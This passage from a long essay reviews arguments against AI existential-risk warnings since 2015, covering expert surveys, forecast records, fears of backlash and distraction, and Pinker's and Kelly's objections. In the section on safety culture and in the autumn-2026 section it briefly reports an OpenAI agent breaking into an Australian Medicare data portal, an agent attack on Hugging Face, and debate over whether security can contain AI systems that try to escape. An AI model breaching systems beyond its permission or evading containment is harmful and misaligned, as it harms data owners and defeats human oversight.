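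It would have been hard to do anything about nuclear weapons in 1500. The timing rule can account for this, because waiting may shorten the work. If people who wait ten years learn enough to finish in eight years instead of 20, they will be ready in year 18, and late 36% of the time instead of 40%. But a ten-year wait only helps if it saves more than ten years of work, which in this example is more than half the job. Hanson's promised decade of notice is also enough only if the job takes less than a decade.

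The philosopher Toby Ord, who takes existential risk very seriously, had reached a partly similar conclusion in July 2014. He argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that it is hard to see far in advance which work will be useful. Somebody who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later find that another risk or another part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that point was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

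Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Changing direction, learning a skill and making an organisation more efficient all help more the sooner they happen. Work that brings in more workers can multiply, and Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement early might yield a hundred hours of work later. Some research also can't start until earlier research is finished. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, since the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

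He therefore advised spending the coming decade setting the course and building up money, people and influence, and leaving most of the specialised research until later. He made exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is real, or that makes the subject respectable enough to attract other scientists. This is the most careful defence of Ng's view that early work is unproductive, but it does not support dropping the subject, because a movement cannot grow if nobody may talk about it.

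Events since then have given Ord and Hanson some support. Hardly anybody in 2015 foresaw language models, and much of the early mathematics of off switches transfers poorly to them. But some early work was soon put to use. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, recounts that in July 2017 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, said OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. That year the two of them and several colleagues published a method for training a system on people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. OpenAI later used a method derived from it to train ChatGPT. The method made language models much better behaved and also much easier to sell, so its effect on the overall risk is debatable, but the work was clearly not too early to be useful. A team of two is also hard to reconcile with Ng's fear that the phantom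 was eating up resources.

Both arguments for waiting depend on how much time is left. Ord was writing when surveys suggested human-level AI in 25 to 35 years, and more than twelve years have passed since then. Hanson wanted to wait for concrete designs, and the systems that companies now sell are concrete enough to test. If superintelligence is ten years away or less, then by his own reasoning, work should start now.

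### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by polling fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a group of distinguished researchers. He asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, and 80 answered. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two figures and wrote in MIT Technology Review that 92.5% of the respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article's headline was that the experts did not think it was a threat to humanity.

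Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, but not whether it was a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about the risk as evidence that experts saw none. This objection is decisive, because somebody who expects superintelligence in 30 years and thinks the preparation will take 20 has good reason to worry, yet would have given the same answer as somebody who never thinks about it.

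AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has put both questions to much larger groups, surveying researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or journals. One question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) compares the first two rounds, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third.

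| Survey round | Respondents | Even chance of such machines by | Years away | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |

The expected wait fell by 21 years between 2016 and 2023. In 2023, researchers also gave a 10% chance that such machines would exist by 2027. All of these dates are much closer than "hundreds of years" away.

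The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and her colleagues asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2047, but when they asked about taking over every occupation, it was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so at least one of the two dates must be badly off, and the survey can be quoted both for and against Ng. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats this sensitivity to wording as a serious weakness of expert surveys, and adds that people who go into AI may be too optimistic about how fast it will progress.

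Only about 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey answered it. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to open it, which would make the profession look more worried than it is. The survey team checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but they couldn't check whether the people who didn't respond were less worried than those who did.

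The wording matters less for the questions about risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that in 2023 the median answer was 5% for all but one of several questions about extinction, and 10% for the other. One version asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

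A median of 5% is 500,000 times Ng's one in 10 million. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since Ng was talking about extinction within a century and the survey question included permanent disempowerment and set no deadline, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. The respondents also write the field's papers, so Ng cannot attribute their answers to ignorance of the technology. In 2023, 68% of them thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but about half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

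AI Impacts surveyed researchers again at the end of 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Alexander reports that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar loss of power, and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Etzioni's headline is no longer tenable given these results, and it may never have been. Alexander adds that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, which makes it hard to blame their answers on a corporate publicity campaign.

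### How the forecasts turned out

The researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 also estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

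Few people did much better on this question. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts put the chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, had argued early in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He gave a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027.

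Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The overestimates came mostly from company leaders and were slight. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026.

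Forecasts of AI's ability to do practical work have gone out of date almost as quickly. METR measures how long a software task, timed by how many hours it takes a human expert, a model can complete 80% of the time. In April 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of between three and four hours for the end of the year from experts, superforecasters and the public. METR added a stronger model to its results on 8 May, while people were still answering the survey, and by Todd's account AI had already reached three hours in April. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037.

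This record covers only 18 months, and much of it consists of test scores. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output, as he and most other forecasters had expected. People have also overestimated AI progress before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. So a defender of Ng may still expect an obstacle nobody has run into yet. The recent surprises don't show when superintelligence will arrive, but they do make it very hard to be confident that it is centuries away.

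Advanced AI might come faster than present trends suggest, in part because AI could take over AI research itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about the timing. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, who see more of the unreleased work but also have more incentive to believe in such growth.

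Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that by September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That month Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, told his newsletter readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that they need not worry about everybody being dead by 2030. He is probably right about that. He was answering a particular prediction and did not claim that the danger would begin after 2030. Still, his reassurance covers four years, while the one Ng gave in 2015 covered hundreds.

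Following Ng's advice would have been risky even if Christiano is wrong. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probability rises evenly between those years, a 20-year effort that began in 2015 would have a 26% chance of finishing too late, in 2035. One that begins in 2026 and finishes in 2046 would have a 48% chance. A survey taken after the events of 2026 would very likely raise both figures.

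In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to tell when transformative AI will arrive, and that nobody should claim to know. He would plan for the whole range of possible dates, which matters most for how people divide the work. Some can work on measures that would help if it arrives in three years, and others on research that will be useful only if it takes twenty.

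People can also change when superintelligence arrives. In the 50-year example, a ten-year delay would make it equally likely to arrive at any time between year 10 and year 60. That would cut the chance of preparation finishing too late from 40% to 20%, provided that it starts now and continues through the delay. Alexander writes that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to suggest coordinating to slow AI down. This suggestion would make little sense if the problem were as distant as overpopulation on Mars.

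## "Do not mention it, or there will be a backlash", from 2015 to now

People can accept that AI may become dangerous and still want everyone to stop saying so. Russell calls this the most extreme form of deflection. Those who favour silence expect warnings to cut off research funding, bring in rules too early, draw attention away from the harm AI already does, or make the danger worse. These predictions are easier to test than most claims about superintelligence because they concern budgets, laws and voters, and people have had more than ten years to see how they turned out.

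### Would warnings dry up the money?

In 2015, Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, said that the "negative campaign" against AI could dry up funding for AI research, except for research on controlling it. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* quotes him as saying that no legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". After a month-long public vote, ITIF gave the award, named after the English weavers who fought the introduction of machines, to the scientists and public figures who had raised the alarm about AI. ITIF (2016) warned that panic could discourage both public and private investment.

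Atkinson also thought that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away, according to Gizmodo Australia. He was asking people to keep quiet about something he considered remote, which made silence seem low-risk.

Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, answered that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years when the debate heated up. Their main example was OpenAI, which had just started with a pledge of a billion dollars. Musk, whom ITIF had called a Luddite, had pledged much of it. They thought an accident was more likely than a warning to threaten funding. If an AI system failed as visibly as the trading programs in the stock market's "Flash Crash", the public might lose confidence in the whole field.

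Other researchers raised the same worry in private. Yampolskiy reports in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that some senior researchers contacted the people who had written a paper on how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI. There can be good reasons not to publish such a paper, but these researchers were concerned about its effect on the development and funding of AI. He lists "Keep it Quiet" among the standard objections to discussing the risk, and says its supporters fear another AI winter, a period when funding for the field collapses.

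AI has been through two such winters, and both times investors left because the technology disappointed them, not because of warnings about its dangers. In Russell's account, the first came after early work on machine learning and translation fell short, and a British government report concluded in 1973 that no part of the field had made the major impact its researchers had promised. The second came when expert systems, programs that companies had bought to do specialists' work, proved inadequate for many of their tasks. Russell's AI course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990 and more than 900 by 2019.

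The 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion, based on the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Russell and Tegmark described OpenAI's first billion dollars as arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history. At the planned rate, these four companies spend that much about every twelve hours, though not all of it on AI.

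This is private money, and Atkinson was thinking mainly of legislators, so it tests only part of his prediction. Investment might also have grown even faster if nobody had warned about the risks. But it is hard to find any sign of the funding shortage he expected.

Russell also answered that if nobody knew about the risks, nobody would fund research on reducing them. Atkinson had taken such funding into account but seems to have counted it as a loss, so the two disagreed partly about what the money was for.

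### Early rules and the quarrel over modified food

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project at Stanford, gave a more careful warning in its first report, published in 2016. It said that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", people would make mistakes that slowed AI's development or drove it underground, impeding work on making it safe and reliable.

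Russell sums up both Atkinson's message and AI100's as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding." That is fair to Atkinson but less fair to AI100, whose panel worried that safety research would suffer and objected to public fear rather than to any mention of risk. AI100's prediction is also harder to test, because it is about how people approach AI in general.

When advisers to David Cameron, then the British prime minister, invited Russell to Downing Street in 2016, they feared that the AI debate was starting to resemble the one over genetically modified organisms, which they believed had led Europe to restrict the production and labelling of modified crops too early and too tightly. Russell thought their concerns had "some validity". He had seen the same thing happen with nuclear power and fossil fuels. Each side comes to distrust the other and refuses to concede any point.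 Supporters of the technology who admit a problem are seen as traitors, as are opponents who suggest a way to reduce it, so the most extreme people end up speaking for both sides.

A possible backlash doesn't mean researchers should keep quiet. Russell concluded that they should "own the risks" and work to reduce them. If the people who understand a technology best won't discuss its dangers, others will discuss them without their input.

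The history of genetic engineering also includes a case where scientists raised the alarm themselves and it went well. In the early 1970s biologists began to worry about splicing genes from one organism into another. They met at Asilomar in California in 1973 and 1975, and agreed first to a moratorium and then to guidelines that matched precautions to the risk of each experiment. They considered some experiments, such as those with toxin genes, too dangerous to allow. The US National Institutes of Health based its own rules on these guidelines, and the research flourished.

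The inventors of recombinant DNA warned of its risks, and their warnings led to workable rules in the laboratory. Genetically modified crops come from the same basic technique, yet they met bitter opposition when they reached European food. Two cases are too few to show what made the difference, but the mention of a risk can't alone explain it.

Warnings about extinction have so far produced few strict rules in the United States. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. A year later he signed a milder law, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee.

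Many voters want restrictions anyway, for local reasons. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% supported banning data centres in their area. When the pollsters offered safety standards as an alternative, support for a ban fell to 38%, and only 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. The institute campaigns for such standards, and a middle option nearly always draws some people away from the extremes. Still, the drop suggests that somebody who fears a ban would gain more by promising safeguards than by saying nothing.

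### "What about the benefits?"

Some people answer any mention of risk by listing AI's benefits. Etzioni complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, told Musk that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis.

Russell called this argument "precisely backwards". If AI had no benefits, nobody would be trying to build it and there would be no danger. And if people fail to control the risks, they will lose the benefits too. His example is nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, countries added new capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate, and Italy gave up nuclear power.

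Russell's first point shows that the benefits and the risk arrive together, but not which is larger. The nuclear example also partly supports the worry about a backlash against AI, because fear spread well beyond the places where the accidents happened, and people lost electricity from plants that might have run safely for decades. But people were reacting to actual meltdowns, and hardly to the engineers who had warned that a meltdown was possible.

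A better version of the benefits reply is that people will die if AI's benefits are delayed. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If warnings delayed by five years an AI system that would have prevented all of those deaths, 6 million more people would die. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million lives on average, not counting anyone born later. A warning can therefore be worth a long delay even if it reduces the risk very little, but a warning that delays useful medicine without making anything safer only does harm.

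Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will eliminate any serious risk from AI, so calling attention to the risk is inappropriate and counterproductive. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could fail and finding ways to prevent it. Saying that the culture makes such warnings unnecessary is like telling every witness to a road accident not to call an ambulance because someone else will.

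This is decisive if Pinker meant that nobody needs to point out failures. He could hold the narrower view that engineers should point them out to each other without telling the public that everyone may die. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026) still separates AI safety from AI doom. The narrower view depends on how well companies handle failures by themselves. On 18 June 2026, an agent built by OpenAI gained access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman 2026), OpenAI told the Australian government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government has found no evidence that anyone's health records were exposed, but a company with a good safety culture would have reported the break-in sooner.

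### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a Physics Today reviewer admired *Human Compatible* but similarly complained that too many people write about superintelligence instead of more pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice. Unlike Atkinson, people who make this objection usually want more regulation of AI.

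Swoboda and colleagues collected several versions of this complaint and reconstructed them as one argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on AI that may exist one day.
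2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI does today.

If both premises are true, then talk of existential risk does distract people. Swoboda and colleagues therefore ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives do have a lot of influence over policy, as in many industries, but tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play risks down. As for steering the discussion, whistleblowers complained in 2024 that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from telling regulators about risks, which would not fit a company that wanted people to talk about danger. Newsom's decisions in 2024 suggest that politicians still attend to present harms.

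The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so one subject can gain it only at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this but grant there may be some trade-offs. For example, somebody worried about present harms might put a lot of work into removing biased material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

They mostly refute the argument as they state it, but their version is easier to refute than it needs to be. Its first premise requires all four effects, whereas a critic needs only one that does real damage. One of the co-authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Nature's editors and Atkinson cannot both be right about investment, since the editors thought that talk of doom encourages investors and Atkinson thought it would scare them off.

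Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains that the disagreement about attention depends on whether interest in extinction increases the total coverage of AI's dangers. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about these dangers, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms. If the articles on extinction double and the total stays at 100, only 60 are left for present harms. But if the new interest raises the total to 150, present harms get 110. Either could happen, so we would have to measure the coverage to find out.

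Häggström describes two early attempts to measure how discussing extreme risks affects support for work on present harms. The first found that attention and money for such work rose considerably during the rest of 2023 after two open letters put extinction in the news, though the release of GPT-4 that spring may account for much of the rise. The second was an experiment in which people who first read about extreme risks were more willing to support action on present ones. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, had expected to find both camps telling each other to be quiet, but he found that nearly all such demands came from people concerned with present harms.

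The largest test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms are within ten years, and how much they would matter.

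Compared with reading nothing, reading about existential risk changed the average ratings as follows:

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
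| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few would look true by luck. After they adjusted for this, only the two increases for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm remained statistically significant. Only the −0.42 fits the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

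Hoes was unsympathetic to the view her results helped. When she announced the paper, she called existential worries "sci-fi doom", as *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes, so it is less likely that she was looking for this result.

The experiments show that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least during the few minutes they spend on a questionnaire. But a minister with one free hour, unlike a participant in an experiment, has to choose between these concerns. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and two others briefed US senators on the danger AI poses to humanity. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complained that nobody from cybersecurity or incident response was in the room. Seats at a meeting are limited, so it is quite plausible that extinction risk distracts policymakers from other harms, even if the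 public's concern isn't a fixed quantity.

### Camps, despair and a race

Russell conceded that there are "valid questions" about how to describe the risks to the media. That concession is compatible with the claim that some warnings backfire by dividing people into camps, making them give up, or speeding up the work they were meant to slow.

After a decade of warnings, AI still divides Americans less than most political subjects do. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in July that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw at least some risk to society from AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, Democrats were 65 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say yes. That large gap was still the smallest for any issue in the survey, and the question was as much about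 Harris and Trump as about AI. The widest demographic split in the AI Policy Institute's poll was by age, with 41% of voters under 35 concerned, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over.

This could change if one party adopted the cause. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concluded that politicising AI makes it harder to mobilise people. They mainly studied AI's effect on work, but the result fits Russell's fear about tribes.

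The AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet are more worried about despair. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, they argue that predictions of doom convince people that catastrophe is inevitable, so they become anxious or depressed instead of looking for solutions. In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling" for publicity and of damaging the mental health of tens of millions of people.

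There is better evidence that such warnings leave people unmoved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

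They suggest three reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about something unlike anything they have experienced. The third reason also explains an apparent exception, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed minds about nuclear war because its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Russell had made much the same point about physicists, who never needed to write books explaining that enriched uranium could be dangerous.

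The experiment ranks messages, but it can't show that any of them did harm, since even the least compelling of the six themes may persuade a few people. Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously and want the public to demand action on AI, so their argument is about which warnings to give first. By the summer of 2026 campaigners also had an example of an order that worked. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages as they heard them. The version that worked with all of them began with jobs, children and privacy, went on to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and only then turned to future catastrophes. Hearing about present harms helped people take the larger risk seriously, which counts against the view that the two subjects compete.

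Telling people that powerful AI is close does not seem to cause panic. In a study described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), two political scientists gave people forecasts of powerful AI arriving at dates from 2026 to 2060. Those who saw the earlier dates worried slightly more about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

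An audience that chooses to listen can react much more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everybody. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. There was no control group, and one of the two researchers, Nate Soares, co-wrote the book. There may have been very few experts, but their reaction weakly suggests that an extreme claim can put off the people who know most. None of these studies measured depression or hopelessness, so the claims LeCun, Chollet and Newport make about mental health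 remain untested.

The fear that talk of AI risk will start a race has more historical support. Russell remarked that calling AI powerful enough to affect the whole world is a compliment to the field. It also advertises AI, because a government that hears superintelligence could give somebody control of the world may decide to build it first. Nature's editors thought talk of doomsday was already feeding competition between countries.

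OpenAI is the best example of warnings speeding up AI development. Musk was among the loudest people warning about AI in 2015, and he helped to found the company that year partly because of those fears. Seven years later it released ChatGPT, which set off the boom that Swoboda and colleagues offer as an alternative to the warnings in explaining the rise in investment. The warnings and the investment are therefore connected to some extent. Google and others would probably have built similar systems before long, so the warnings may have brought the boom forward by only a year or two. But this is a reason to be careful about what one does in response to a warning, such as founding another AI company, rather than a reason to stay silent, which would not undo the boom now.

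### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing AI, and warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Franzen (2026) describes these events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

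Atkinson had not imagined that the warnings would come from people whose companies depend on investors. The subject also interested the public this time, contrary to what Trippenbach and colleagues might have predicted. Coxon's post spread very widely, and politicians had to say what they thought.

Some of the reaction was as tribal as Russell had feared. People apparently on the political right spread false claims about Coxon's career and portrayed him as a Democratic operative. Marcus thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse, but he defended Coxon against these attacks.

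On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

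Nobody can say how much of this was due to the warnings, since the attack on Hugging Face was also recent. But it isn't the backlash that the British advisers feared. The president first responded with mockery, then within two months moved some way towards the people he had mocked. He did not agree to any strict rules, so the outcome is more disappointing for people who want such rules than for those who oppose them.

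Speaking up has also brought a more practical danger, that of being sued. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, in effect made an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit concerns calls for rivals to slow down together, so it does not apply to a scientist who merely describes a risk. Even if the subscribers lose, it could make executives more careful about what they say.

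Korman makes the harshest charge of that autumn, that the people giving the warnings "are the risk". He says they imagine a superintelligence clever enough to get round any security measure, so ordinary cybersecurity is useless against it by definition and the only hope is to make sure the machine doesn't want to do harm. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that anyone expecting to contain such systems through human ingenuity is going to "have a bad time". Korman fears that companies which think this way will neglect the ordinary protections that could have prevented breaches like the one at Medicare.

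Korman is right that the definition settles the question in advance, as it does in Russell's answer about the off switch. The definition doesn't apply to today's agents, which ordinary security can often stop. But Korman offers little evidence that belief in superintelligence made anyone careless. A company can be slow to report a breach without believing in superintelligence, and the same companies have also worked on monitoring their agents. Someone who expects machines to try to escape has an extra reason to pay for good security, even if he doubts that it will hold forever.

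## "It cannot be built, it will want nothing, and only the ignorant worry": replies since 2015 that reject the premise

People who want silence about the risk accept that there may be one, but other critics reject that premise. They argue that nobody can build a superintelligence, that it would have no drive to harm anyone, or that the worry comes from ignorance or greed. Steven Pinker has made several of these arguments over the years and defended them again in autumn 2026, in a long public exchange with Scott Alexander.

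### Chimpanzees and short-term memory

AI100's first report, in 2016, said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". This astonished Russell, who knew of no earlier case of serious AI researchers publicly calling superhuman AI impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The panel gave no argument, and he could not imagine any evidence that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

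Russell reads slightly too much into the sentence. The panel wrote "probably", and a race of movie-style robots is stranger than a very capable program in a data centre. He also suspects the panel of tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against attack, although he objects when others explain his own views by his motives. But he is right about the substance. Even Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against Bostrom's argument, starts its list of Bostrom's premises with the observation that thinking minds exist. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing could ever think better.

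Russell had also heard people argue that concerns about superintelligence are overblown because no physical quantity, including intelligence, can be infinite. But AI could be dangerous without being infinitely intelligent, just as a car can run somebody over at a finite speed.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. One person may be better with shapes and another with people, and it makes little sense to ask whether AlphaGo is more intelligent than a search engine.

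Russell pointed out that a machine could be better than people on every dimension that matters, and even Kelly would then have to call it smarter. Russell's main answer doesn't depend on such a machine. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's standard people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

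So one species can hold power over another without beating it at everything, but the example doesn't show which abilities are needed. People got so far ahead of chimpanzees largely through language and by passing on what they learned. A machine could be superb at mathematics and still lack the abilities it would need to take power from people. Kelly's premise is a good reason to ask about particular abilities, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, but not a reason to stop investigating the risk.

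It also matters how much is gained by improving an ability beyond the human level. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania recounts an email discussion that began with his article on the diminishing returns to intelligence. In noughts and crosses, more intelligence soon stops helping, since even a superintelligence can only draw with a careful ten-year-old. In Go, programs turned out to be able to play much better than the best humans. Nobody knows whether persuading people is more like Go or noughts and crosses.

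### Pinker's mechanism and Alexander's trend

The argument over what intelligence is resumed in September 2026, when Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and made four arguments in writing instead.

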